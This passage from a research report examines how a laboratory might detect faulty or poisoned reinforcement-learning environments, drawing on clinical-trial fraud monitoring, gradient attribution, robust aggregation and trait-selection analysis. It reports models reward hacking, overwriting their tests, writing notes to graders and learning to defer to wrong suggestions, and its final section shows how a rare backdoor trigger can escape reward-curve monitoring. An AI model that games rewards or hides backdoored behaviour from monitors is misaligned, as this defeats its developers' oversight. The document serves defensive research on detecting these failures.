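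Suppliers of unusual tasks also risk being flagged wrongly, because their reward curves may look odd only because there are too few similar tasks to compare them with. Adjusting for task family helps only if several suppliers make tasks in that family. If one supplier makes them all, no statistical model can separate the supplier's effect from the family's. The laboratory could buy a few similar tasks from other suppliers for comparison.

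## Clinical trials as a test of monitoring suppliers by statistics

Sponsors, the companies and institutions that run clinical trials, have a problem much like that of a laboratory that buys environments. A large trial collects data from dozens or hundreds of hospitals and clinics, called centres, and some of the data will be wrong or invented. Sponsors have traditionally sent monitors to every centre to compare the reported data with medical records. *A statistical approach to central monitoring of data quality in clinical trials* (Venet, Doffagne and colleagues, 2012) puts the cost of on-site monitoring at up to 30% of a large trial's budget.

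Central statistical monitoring compares data across a trial's centres so that the sponsor can send monitors where something looks wrong. Venet and colleagues cite a review of 268 problems that monitors found on visits during an HIV trial in Africa. Of these, 76 were already visible in the central database, extra checks there could have found another 179, and only 13 required a visit. So 95% could have been detected without a visit, but this figure is probably optimistic because it is easier to design a check for a problem someone has already found.

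### Many tests, one score

Every centre in a trial follows the same protocol and fills in the same forms, so its data should resemble the other centres' data except for chance and real differences between patients. Errors can change the data in several ways. A badly calibrated instrument shifts the average or widens the spread, and careless staff leave values missing. Invented values tend to vary too little, because people are bad at imitating randomness. In one eye-disease trial, a centre reported almost the same blood pressure for a patient at every visit. Each value was plausible by itself, so a monitor checking the forms one by one might well have missed the pattern.

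Nobody knows in advance which variable will reveal a problem, so the software tests all of them, including averages, spreads, missing values, correlations and the share of visits at weekends. The tests have to allow for honest differences between centres. For measurements such as height, Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2014), in *Linear mixed-effects models for central statistical monitoring of multicenter clinical trials*, use the model

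measurement = overall mean + centre effect + patient effect

variance of a centre's average = variance between centres + variance between patients / number of patients

This has the same form as the additive correction for funnel plots. In one trial, heights had a standard deviation of 3.55 cm between centres and 9.48 cm between patients. At the 5% level, a centre with 100 patients would therefore be unusual if its average height was at least 7.2 cm from the overall mean. For a centre with four patients, the threshold would be 11.6 cm.

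For yes/no events, such as whether a blood test is missing, Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2016), in *Use of the Beta-Binomial Model for Central Statistical Monitoring*, let each centre have its own true rate. These rates follow a beta distribution with mean μ, and a number ρ between 0 and 1 describes how much they differ. For a centre with n patients,

probability of k events = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

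where α = μ(1/ρ − 1), β = (1 − μ)(1/ρ − 1), C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients from n, and B is the beta function. If ρ is zero, all centres have the same rate and the model becomes the ordinary binomial. In the trials that Desmet and colleagues have seen, ρ is usually between 0.01 and 0.05.

Suppose that 10% of patients in a trial lack a blood test, and that ρ is 0.05. The centres' true rates then have a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. For a centre with 20 patients, the two models give:

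| Patients without a test | Binomial | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% | 23.6% |
| 1 or 2 | 55.5% | 44.3% |
| 3 to 5 | 31.2% | 26.7% |
| 6 or more | 1.1% | 5.5% |

If six tests are missing, the p-value is twice the figure in the last row, because the test covers both high and low rates. The p-value is 0.02 under the binomial model, which flags the centre at the 5% level, but 0.11 under the beta-binomial model, which does not.

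The binomial and beta-binomial p-values differ much more for big centres. In a real trial, one centre was missing 165 of 866 laboratory values, or 19%, compared with about 11% overall. Its p-value was 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ under the binomial model and 0.002 under the beta-binomial. Both models flag this centre, but the binomial would probably have flagged many sound centres too.

The last step combines a centre's p-values, of which there are usually at least 500. de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?*, describe how the software from CluePoints, a company that sells such monitoring, does this. It averages the logarithms of the p-values, giving less weight to tests that largely duplicate one another. It then uses resampling to find how often chance would produce so extreme an average. The data inconsistency score is

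score = −log₁₀(p-value of the weighted average)

The software flags centres that score above 1.3, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. It does not correct for the number of centres, because the designers prefer too many flags to too few.

### Trials with known or planted faults

The Second European Stroke Prevention Study enrolled 7,040 patients at 60 centres from 1989. One centre enrolled 438 patients, most of whom were real but never received the trial's drugs. The organisers suspected fraud early. Intensive monitoring and an outside audit were inconclusive, but tests of blood samples eventually settled the question.

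de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, ran 838 tests on each centre in this trial. The analyst did not know where the fraud was or what form it took. Five centres scored above 1.3, and the fraudulent one came second. Its laboratory results and blood pressures varied too little, and it had reported no minor side effects. The centre with the highest score was honest but had older and sicker patients.

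De Viron and colleagues repeated the analysis on earlier versions of the data. The fraudulent centre first stood out in May 1991, when it had a quarter of its final data, 13 months before the organisers' own detailed statistical assessment. But de Viron's team used a cleaned database, which made detection easier than it would have been at the time.

van den Bor, Vaessen and colleagues (2017), in *A computationally simple central monitoring procedure, effectively applied to empirical trial data*, found the same centre with only seven analyses of the data collected when patients enrolled. Each analysis flags about 10% of centres, and three flags make a centre suspicious. If the analyses were independent, chance alone would give 2.6% of sound centres three or more flags. The procedure's success is not independent confirmation, because both teams looked for the same fraud, and van den Bor and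 colleagues ask for tests on other trials.

*Central statistical monitoring* (2013) tested five risk scores on a trial in which nine of 109 centres had fabricated data. The scores ranked a fraudulent centre above an honest one 90% to 95% of the time, but they had been fitted to those same centres. The second trial used to check them contained no fabrication, so it could measure only false alarms.

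Because few frauds are known, researchers can test a monitoring method by planting faults in real data. Trotta, Kabeya and colleagues did this in *Detection of atypical data in multicenter clinical trials using unsupervised statistical monitoring* (2019). They altered data from a Japanese trial of stomach cancer patients and gave the data to a team that did not know which centres were affected. The false alarm rate stayed below 7% in every scenario. Detection worked well when one or a few centres had altered data, and improved as the alterations affected more patients and variables.

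In other studies, monitors visited centres to check whether the flags were right. In *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits*, by Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues (2015), a senior monitor visited 12 centres with high statistical scores and nine comparison centres, including low-scoring ones that local staff thought might have problems. The monitor found something wrong at 11 of the high-scoring centres and at two of the comparison centres. Most of the findings were minor.

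A controlled study by Stenning and colleagues had a less encouraging result. It used triggers, which are fixed limits on measures chosen in advance, instead of comparing all the data. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021), a review of 30 reports, states that monitors found major or critical problems at 37 of 42 triggered centres (88%) and 34 of 42 others (81%). Excluding problems with renewing patients' consent, the gap widened to 86% against 60%. Most triggered centres did have serious problems, but mainly because such problems were so common overall.

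| Test | Bad centres flagged | Other centres flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Badly calibrated thermometers in a real trial | 10 of 12 | 2 of 206 |
| Fraud in the stroke trial, CluePoints software | 1 of 1 | 4 of 59 |
| Fabricated data simulated with physicians' help | 1 of 3 | 1 of 19 |
| Visits guided by statistics, any finding | 11 of 13 | 1 of 8 |
| Visits guided by triggers, major or critical finding | 37 of 71 | 5 of 13 |

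The thermometer figures come from Desmet and colleagues, and the simulated fabrication row comes from a study by O'Kelly that Cragg and colleagues include. The rows are not directly comparable, because a faulty thermometer affects every patient while a consent problem may not appear in the data. Cragg and colleagues concluded that no method had yet proved reliable enough for wider use in deciding which centres to visit.

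### Whether flagged centres improve

The largest study, by de Viron and colleagues, followed 1,111 flagged centres in 159 trials. All had scores above 1.3 and at least one odd result that staff had decided to investigate. By the time staff closed their investigations, the score had fallen in 83% of cases, and in 64% it was below 1.3. At one centre, for instance, a suspiciously high response to treatment turned out to be a data entry error, which staff corrected.

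Some scores would have fallen anyway through regression to the mean, because a centre that looks extreme partly by chance will usually look less extreme later. In two older trials without central monitoring, the scores of 24 of 43 flagged centres (56%) had fallen by the end.

The difference between 83% and 56% is large but hard to interpret. Nobody assigned trials to monitoring at random, and the comparison group had only two trials. In the monitored trials, the study left out centres where staff had dismissed every flag because it had an innocent explanation, such as unusually old patients. The comparison group included such centres, and there was no particular reason to expect their scores to fall. Four of the five authors work for CluePoints and the fifth owns shares in it. The study also doesn't measure how many problems the software missed.

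### Small centres and common faults

Small centres are the method's main weakness. In simulations by Desmet and colleagues, a faulty centre with two patients was practically undetectable unless the event was rare elsewhere. Under the beta-binomial formula with ρ at 0.05, the p-value is 0.03 if both patients have an event that normally affects 10% of patients. If the event normally affects half of patients, the p-value is 0.53, and no possible result from two patients would trigger a flag.

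*A New Centralized Statistical Monitoring Method for Detecting Atypical Distribution* (Niangoran, Barbieri and colleagues, 2024) proposes a Bayesian version of the model. In simulations, its false alarm rates were below 10% when the atypical centre had at least 150 patients, and between 10% and 25% when it had fewer.

The method also fails when a fault is common, for the same reason that environments whose pass rates all jump together can hide one another. If the faulty centres are all wrong by the same very large amount, the 5% threshold catches them only if they make up less than 20.65% of all centres. Above that share, a larger error makes them less likely to be flagged.

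Median-based methods help when faults are common. In simulations by Desmet and colleagues with 30% faulty observations, they detected far more of the faults than the standard model did. With 2%, they detected hardly any more and raised more false alarms, so the standard model suits trials where few centres are faulty. Faults may be more common in training environments, given how many faulty ones Anthropic and General Reasoning found.

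### Recent work and the regulators' guideline

Much of the evidence comes from people connected with CluePoints. *Enhancing Data Quality in Clinical Trials* (2026) describes an open-source alternative, the Clinical Trial Anomaly Spotter, which several companies validated. *Quantifying Eligibility Pattern Shifts* (2026) checks for problems earlier, in the kinds of patients each centre enrols. It compares whole distributions because two centres can have the same average but very different extremes.

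Fabrication may also be getting harder to detect. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) warns that invented patient data can be statistically plausible and pass automated checks. It cites an audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* found false data in 44% of 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020. If a single team invents an entire trial, comparing centres does not help, because there is no genuine data to compare against.

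ICH E6(R3), the international guideline for good clinical practice, supports centralised monitoring but does not require it. The guideline was adopted in final form on 6 January 2025, according to Quanticate's *ICH E6(R3) Guidance* (2025). In the text quoted by IntuitionLabs (2026), sponsors should take "a proportionate and risk-based approach to quality management" and, where relevant, set acceptable ranges in advance. Monitoring "may include" centralised monitoring. *Enhancing Data Quality in Clinical Trials* reports that the guideline recommends monitoring the completeness, range and variability of the data.

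Setting ranges in advance would be useful for training environments too, because a jump in reward is harder to explain away if it crosses a limit written down before the run.

### From hospitals to environment suppliers

Nobody appears to have tested central statistical monitoring on environment suppliers, so the case for using it there rests on an analogy with clinical trials. A training run has many environments from a smaller number of suppliers, and reading rollouts, like visiting hospitals, is slow and expensive. A laboratory could treat each supplier as a centre and each environment as a patient, then test everything the run records, including pass rates, jumps, response lengths, crashes and repeated scores.

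The thermometers are an encouraging precedent. All the faulty ones came from one batch used in one country, just as a faulty template might appear in many environments from one supplier. The shifted temperatures were still within the allowed range, so routine checks on individual values missed the error. It became obvious only when the software pooled data from many patients at each centre.

Suppliers are harder to compare than hospitals because they sell different tasks, while patients are roughly comparable from one hospital to another. Even in the stroke trial, the highest score went to an honest centre with unusual patients, and honest outliers would be common among suppliers. A mixed-effects model would therefore estimate a large variance between suppliers and miss moderate faults. It would be safer to monitor quantities that should not depend on the kind of task, such as missing files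 or sessions with two final results, much as a trial can be checked for weekend visits when it does not allow them.

Another remedy comes from randomised trials, where statisticians can compare the benefit of the treatment over the placebo at each centre. Patients' outcomes may differ between centres, but this benefit should be about the same everywhere. A laboratory could similarly run two saved copies of its model, from before and after a stretch of training, on every supplier's environments and compare the gains. This would cancel differences in starting difficulty, but the model would still improve faster on some kinds of task than others for legitimate reasons.

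A dishonest doctor also has to invent plausible numbers, and many of the tests work because people do this badly. A supplier writes only the task, and the model's own attempts produce the rewards, so someone who plants a flaw has no random-looking data to fake. An exploit also tends to raise the success rate, while fabricated data often vary too little.

Tests for excessive regularity could still catch some exploits. The identical scores in General Reasoning's interpreter task were much like the copied blood pressures. Such tests are less useful on pass/fail tasks, where identical rewards are normal.

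More data usually make a trial centre easier to judge, but in training the model changes as the data arrive, so rollouts from step 100 and step 1,000 do not measure the same thing. If a supplier's environments join the run late, they also start with a more capable model than the others did. The laboratory would have to compare suppliers over the same training steps, which leaves less data for each comparison and makes the small-centre problem worse.

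A late alarm also does more harm in training than in a clinical trial. The organisers of the stroke trial excluded the fraudulent centre's data, and the results hardly changed. A laboratory cannot delete what a model has learned from one supplier, so it may have to return to an earlier saved copy, as Anthropic did. Detection after a quarter of the data was a good result for the stroke trial, but in the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, a model learned to overwrite its tests within about 100 steps.

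A laboratory may also have too few suppliers for this kind of test. De Viron and colleagues advise using their method only in trials with at least five centres. With five suppliers, a single bad one is 20% of the total, so even an enormous fault would put it only 2.0 standard deviations from the mean, barely past the 1.96 needed for a flag at the 5% level. With so few suppliers, a laboratory would do better to compare individual environments and then check who made the flagged ones.

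Study designs from medicine could be used to test statistical monitoring of suppliers. A laboratory could plant known flaws in a few suppliers' environments during a small training run, then see whether analysts who haven't been told where the flaws are can find them. In a production run, auditors could read rollouts from equal numbers of flagged and unflagged environments without knowing which were which. Without the unflagged group, a high rate of defects among flagged environments might only mean that most environments have defects, as most centres did in the study by Stenning and colleagues.

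## Gradient contributions by environment and robust aggregation

Unlike a clinical trial centre, which affects the result only through the data it reports, an environment affects the model through the gradient, and its rewards show only part of that effect. A laboratory can measure the rest because each update is a sum with one term per environment. Researchers have compared gradient sizes between tasks in language-model training. The best-known rules for ignoring suspicious gradients come from distributed learning, and nobody appears to have published a test of them on training environments.

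### Splitting an update

At each step, the training software averages the gradients of all the rollouts in the batch. If w is an environment's share of the rollouts and g is their average gradient, the environment's gradient contribution is c = w × g, and

total gradient = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K

for K environments. Three measures follow from this sum, where |c| is the length, or norm, of a vector and "rest" is the total without the environment's own contribution:

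norm share = |c| / sum of all the norms

alignment = (c · rest) / (|c| × |rest|)

share of movement = (c · total) / |total|²

The alignment is a cosine, which is 1 if the environment pushes the model in the same direction as the rest, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. The shares of movement add up to 1, and an environment that pushes the model against the total movement has a negative share.

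A real gradient has millions or billions of coordinates, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the first coordinate affects general coding skill. Five environments supply equal numbers of rollouts, and the second coordinate affects something that matters mainly in one of them, environment E.

| Environment | Gradient | Norm share | Alignment | Share of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.1) | 11% | 0.61 | 11% |
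| B | (1.2, −0.1) | 13% | 0.42 | 10% |
| C | (0.8, 0.2) | 9% | 0.75 | 10% |
| D | (1.1, 0.0) | 12% | 0.51 | 10% |
| E | (0.1, 5.0) | 55% | 0.07 | 59% |

Environment E supplies a fifth of the rollouts but more than half of the parameter update, in a direction almost unrelated to the other environments' contributions. The model might be learning to cheat in E, or learning a skill that no other environment teaches, and these measurements can't distinguish the two.

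A laboratory can also keep running totals of the norms and vectors of each environment's gradient contributions. The sum of the norms measures the total amount of pushing, while the vector sum gives the net push on the model and is better at revealing a weak but steady push. A push of 0.1 in the same direction at each of 1,000 steps adds up to 100, while random noise of size 1 at each step typically adds up to only about 32.

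Most training software uses an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its usual size before applying the update. The laboratory can still split the update by environment if it divides each environment's contribution by the same numbers. It should do this before computing the norm shares and alignments, because the division can change both.

### Why a large norm need not mean much learning

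The pass rate alone can change an environment's norm considerably. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, so environments that are otherwise alike have expected gradients of these relative sizes:

| Pass rate | Very large groups | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
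| 0% or 100% | 0 | 0 |

With groups of 16 rollouts, an environment's expected gradient grows about 13-fold as its pass rate rises from 1% to 50%, whether the model has learned the task or found a way to cheat. It then shrinks as the pass rate approaches 100%.

A single successful rollout gets a large advantage when success is rare. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies how models learn to fool language-model judges. The judges accepted 14.7% of exploit attempts on both easy and hard prompts, but each accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones.

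An environment that contributes no gradient may still be unsound. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a model that had to give a decision and the reasons for it. When the reward depended only on the decision, 137 of 150 training steps gave no learning signal, because the model was already getting the decision right. Meanwhile, the average score for the reasons fell slightly, from 0.731 to 0.714. When the reward checked the reasons exactly, that score reached 0.871.

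Response length also affects how much each response contributes to the gradient. Averaging over all tokens (words or parts of words), as *DAPO* does, gives long responses more weight. If the software averages within each response first, long responses may have smaller gradients than short ones, because the gradients from different tokens partly cancel. If the token gradients were unrelated, the norm of their average would shrink with the square root of the length, so a 10,000-token response would have a tenth of the norm of a 100-token one.

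Neither pass rates nor lengths explain the largest measured differences in gradient size between tasks. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three models of three to seven billion parameters with GRPO, drawing equally from every task. One task mix contained programming, a number puzzle, competition mathematics and financial questions, and the other contained three kinds of mathematics. In the first mix, the squared gradient norm for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics. In the second, the squared norm for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the other tasks. Its gradient was therefore up to 5.7 times as large, which is like raising the learning rate for arithmetic by the same factor.

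The tasks with large gradients did not improve correspondingly faster. Programming had one of the smallest increases in reward in its mix, and arithmetic had the smallest in the second half of training. When Wu and colleagues drew more training prompts from tasks with large gradients, average test accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. For Qwen-7B on the mathematics mix, it fell from 69.7% to 66.0%. Average accuracy should have risen if large gradients had indicated more room for improvement.

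Wu and colleagues' explanation is that tasks differ in how sharply reward changes with the model's parameters. On a steep task, a small remaining gap in performance can produce a large gradient. Within one task, the squared gradient norm should still shrink roughly in proportion to the gap. The explanation depends on assumptions about the shape of the reward function that language-model training may not satisfy, and they do not identify what makes one task steeper than another.

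They also checked whether a simpler factor explained gradient size. Response length showed no consistent relationship with it, as they expected, because their training averaged over tokens. Prompt length didn't either, since the financial questions had long prompts and large gradients, but arithmetic had the shortest prompts, at 105 tokens on average. The average absolute advantage tracked the gradient norm well within each task but not between tasks.

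This limits what gradient norms can add to a monitor. A rule that compared norms across task families would have flagged arithmetic, although nothing was apparently wrong with it. Comparing an environment with its own history avoids that problem, but within a task the norm largely follows the absolute advantage. For pass/fail rewards, the absolute advantage averages 2√(p(1 − p)) in a large group with pass rate p, which the laboratory can already calculate from the reward curve. The gradient's direction is more likely to contain new information.

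### Measuring contributions at a reasonable cost

Backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradient, normally sums the contributions from all the rollouts. To get a separate gradient for each environment, the software has to process the rollouts one environment at a time and store each subtotal. This needs little extra arithmetic but a lot of memory. For a model with four billion parameters, one gradient in 32-bit numbers takes 16 gigabytes, so storing one for each of 1,000 environments would take 16 terabytes.

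Wu and colleagues reduced computation by calculating gradients only for the last attention block, one of 36 similar layers in Qwen-3B. When they checked the first and middle blocks, the gradient norms were similar in size and the same tasks had the largest norms, although the earlier blocks were noisier. They did not check whether the last block also preserves the angles between the environments' gradients.

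The software can also compress gradients randomly. It assigns each parameter at random to one of 10,000 cells, gives it a random plus or minus sign, and adds up the signed gradients in each cell. Unless a few parameters dominate, the cosine between two compressed gradients differs from the true cosine by only about 0.01. A thousand compressed gradients take 40 megabytes.

Noise is harder to remove. If an environment has B independent groups of rollouts in a batch, then

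average measured squared norm = true squared norm + noise of one group / B

If the true squared norm is 1 and the noise of one group is 1,000, the measured squared norm will be about 6 for an environment with 200 groups and about 51 for an equally influential one with 20. The smaller environment looks more influential only because it has less data. Noise also pulls alignments towards zero. With 20 groups, a true alignment of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.07, even if the laboratory knew the rest of the gradient exactly.

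Wu and colleagues removed this bias from the norm by splitting each batch in half and taking the dot product of the two average gradients. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so it cancels on average. They then smoothed the results over time, with a weight of 0.95 on the previous value. In a run with thousands of environments, many will contribute one group or none at a given step. Measurements of those environments would have to be combined over many steps, and the model changes during that time.

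### Rules for ignoring false gradients

In distributed learning, many machines calculate gradients on their own data and a server averages them. Some machines may be faulty or controlled by an attacker and send arbitrary numbers, which researchers call Byzantine behaviour. A single false gradient can shift a plain average by any amount, so researchers have developed aggregation rules that limit its effect. A laboratory could apply the same rules to gradient contributions by treating each environment as a machine.

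The laboratory, however, calculates every gradient itself, so a supplier cannot send a false one. A supplier can only decide which behaviour earns reward, and the model has to produce that behaviour before the reward has any effect. This restricts a malicious supplier, but it also means the gradient comes from real behaviour and need not look unusual.

Four common rules are:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each coordinate separately.
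- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each coordinate, then averages the others.
- Krum keeps a single gradient. With n gradients of which at most f are false, it adds up each gradient's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the gradient with the smallest sum.
- Clipping shortens any gradient above a set length to that length, then takes the average.

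The table applies these aggregation rules to the five gradients above. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end, Krum allows for one false gradient, and the clipping limit is 1.25. The error is the distance between each rule's result and the average of the honest gradients, which includes E only if E is honest.

| Rule | Result | Error if E is false | Error if E is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.84, 1.04) | 1.01 | 0 |
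| Coordinate-wise median | (1.00, 0.10) | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean | (0.97, 0.10) | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Krum | (1.10, 0.00) | 0.09 | 1.07 |
| Clipping | (0.83, 0.29) | 0.31 | 0.75 |

The median, trimmed mean and Krum remove nearly all of environment E's influence, whether E is poisoned or teaches a rare but legitimate skill. Clipping removes only part of that influence, so it has a substantial error in both cases.

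The clipping in this example applies to each environment separately. Training software commonly clips the total gradient instead. This shortens the whole update without changing its direction, so it doesn't reduce one environment's influence relative to the others.

### Honest contributors have to be similar

No aggregation rule can solve the problem in the table, because a rule receives the same five gradients and gives the same result whether E is false or honest. The correct answer is (1.03, 0.05) if E is false and (0.84, 1.04) if E is honest. These are 1.01 apart, so the rule's error must be at least 0.50 in at least one case.

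The argument works for any number of environments. Suppose a share δ of the gradients lie at a distance D from the others, which all agree. Depending on whether that share is honest, the correct average moves by δD, so the error can be as large as δD/2 or more. If everyone is honest, the variance of the gradients is δ(1 − δ)D². Putting the two together gives

worst-case squared error ≥ δ × honest variance / (4(1 − δ))

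The floor is therefore roughly proportional to the share of bad environments times the variance among honest ones. Collecting more rollouts does not lower it, because this variance comes from real differences between environments, not sampling noise.

Gradients can easily vary a lot between honest environments. If 25 environments produce gradients of equal length in unrelated directions, the spread of those gradients is about five times the length of their average. An aggregation rule that must handle one bad environment among 25, and any honest gradients with that spread, can be wrong by half the length of the average update.

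*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) states the similarity condition formally. For any two honest contributors i and j, the average squared distance between their vectors must not exceed a fixed limit:

average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|² ≤ ρ²

The paper's method, bucketing, averages gradients in random groups of s before applying a robust rule, which makes the rule's inputs more alike. This reduces the variance from ρ² to ρ²/s, but one bad gradient corrupts its whole bucket, so the bad share can rise from δ of the gradients to δs of the buckets. With 5% bad environments, buckets of two halve the variance and can raise the bad share to 10%. With buckets of ten, half of the buckets may be bad, and a median no longer works.

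*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that bucketing does not guarantee any reduction in the worst case, since an unlucky draw can put similar gradients together. Its method replaces each gradient with the average of its nearest neighbours, and in its experiments this estimated the honest average more accurately than bucketing did. In the five-gradient example, allowing for one false gradient, the method would turn each of A to D into (1.03, 0.05). A median would then return the average of those four, which is ideal if E is poisoned but removes E's contribution completely if E is honest.

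Training environments can violate the similarity condition badly. In the runs by Wu and colleagues, the gradients of sound tasks differed in length by a factor of up to 5.7, even within mathematics. The squared distance between gradients of length 1 and 5.7 is about 22 if they point the same way and about 33 if their directions are unrelated. A limit ρ² loose enough to include such pairs would also admit a poisoned environment with a gradient of ordinary size.

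Groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails also cause problems because their gradient is zero. If more than half of the environments have zero gradients at some step, the coordinate-wise median is zero for every parameter and the model learns nothing at that step. Krum would probably select a zero gradient too. Dropping the zero gradients first would help, but the median still fails if each skill depends on different parameters. If only 10% of environments have a substantial gradient for a given parameter, the median for that parameter stays close to zero, however large and consistent those gradients are.

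A laboratory could apply the rules within task families, where gradients should be more alike. This requires several environments per family that teach the same skill, and a flaw shared by most of them would look normal. The laboratory could also leave the update unchanged and use unusual norms or alignments only to choose environments for review. A false alarm then takes some of a reviewer's time, whereas the same mistake by a robust rule prevents the model from learning a skill, possibly without anyone noticing.

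A laboratory can confine a suspicious gradient to removable parameters instead of discarding it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) adds a small set of new parameters to the model and lets rollouts flagged by a monitor update only those. Removing these parameters after training reduced or eliminated reward hacking while keeping improvements on the intended tasks, even though the monitor made systematic errors. In the same environments, penalising flagged rollouts taught models to hack in ways the monitor missed. The main experiments used models with up to eight billion parameters. A laboratory could also route updates from a whole flagged environment into their own removable parameters and decide after a review whether to keep them, but this use is untested.

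### Which environments spread a trait

The alignment of an environment's gradient with the rest of the update is a crude measure, because most of what the model learns from the rest is harmless. A developer worried about a particular behaviour would rather know which environments make it more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for such questions called trait selection decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait. Apollo Research reports that it verified the framework empirically across several reinforcement learning pipelines.

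Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, take a related approach using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be a score for how strongly a response shows the trait, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

The first term, selection, is positive when the update makes responses with the trait more likely. The second term is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, since a flattering response is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. For example, if 10% of responses show such a trait and an update makes those responses 1.2 times as likely on average, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the trait rises to 12%.

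Soubki and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, did three training runs at each setting, and measured how much wrong suggestions changed the model's answers.

| Suggestions that were right in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
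|---|---|
| 10% or 25% | None |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

A control model trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. The grading was correct, yet some environments still trained a model to defer to the user. The reward curve would hardly have looked alarming, because a model that follows every suggestion has a pass rate equal to the share of suggestions that are correct, such as 75% or 90%.

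The covariance predicted the final change in this behaviour to within 0.016, averaged over the runs at each setting. In a second experiment, which tracked 15 internal features of a larger model during mathematics training, predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. The Price equation is true by algebra, so these experiments test only whether a limited sample is enough to estimate its terms. The sample in the arithmetic runs was fairly large, since each update used 128 training responses and estimating the covariance took another 2,048.

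Each of these language-model experiments trained on a single kind of task, so Soubki and colleagues had no environments to compare. But for small updates, the selection term can be split in the same way as the gradient. If ∇T is the direction in parameter space that raises the average trait fastest, then

change in trait ≈ learning rate × (c₁ · ∇T + c₂ · ∇T + … + c_K · ∇T)

Each term is one environment's pressure on the trait. To estimate ∇T, the laboratory can score held-out responses for the trait and calculate a gradient as if that score were the reward. This takes one gradient per trait in addition to the contributions the laboratory has already measured. With Adam, the contributions need the same rescaling as before. The approximation is less accurate for large steps. Noise will hide weak pressures in any single step, so running totals would be more useful.

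The Price equation accounts for a change after it has happened, whereas other work tries to forecast it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) models the growth of a behaviour from how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. It predicts that the reward itself increases at a rate equal to a constant times the standard deviation of rewards within a group. With the constant fitted on one run, predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79 across 318 runs.

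*Which Loopholes Get Found?* applies similar reasoning to exploits. If a judge accepts a share a of answers that use a loophole and a share q₀ of the starting model's answers overall, the score for that loophole is

how often the model uses it × (a − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

Training therefore makes a loophole that works 40% of the time less common if the judge already accepts 50% of answers. In the main runs, this score ranked a loophole that the model later exploited above one that it did not 99.3% of the time. *SimHack* ranks tasks by how strongly they spread a hack, which is a similar estimate made from labelled behaviour instead of gradients.

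All these methods require someone to specify the behaviour first. Anthropic's staff had already noticed the notes to "the reviewer" when they traced them to particular environments. Measuring how strongly each environment encouraged the model to write such notes could have identified the same environments, but it could not have been used to discover the notes.

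## Poisoning experiments that leave the reward curve unchanged

A poisoned environment can leave the reward curve almost unchanged. This happens if the unwanted behaviour earns the same reward as the intended one, or if it appears on too few inputs to affect the average much. Most of the attacks below plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger.

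### How little a rare behaviour can move the average

Suppose a share ε of prompts contain the trigger, and the poison changes the pass rate on those prompts from p to p′ without affecting any others. Then

change in mean pass rate = ε × (p′ − p)

If the unwanted behaviour earns the same reward as the intended one, p′ equals p, so the mean does not change, however common the trigger is. If the rewards differ, the mean changes by at most ε. A trigger in 0.5% of prompts can shift the mean pass rate by at most half a percentage point, and by that much only if the pass rate on those prompts goes from 0% to 100% or from 100% to 0%.

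At a pass rate of 50%, the mean over 64 independent rollouts has a standard error of √(0.25/64), or 0.0625, which is 12.5 times the largest possible shift. Most steps would not contain the trigger. If the 64 rollouts are 16 attempts at each of four prompts, only about 2% of steps would.

Pooling rollouts reduces the noise:

| Rollouts pooled | Standard error (percentage points) | Largest possible shift, in standard errors |
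|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.25 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 90,000 | 0.17 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 10 |

These figures are for independent rollouts and a known baseline. If the model attempts each task 16 times and the tasks' pass rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, reaching three standard errors takes about 430,000 rollouts instead of 90,000.

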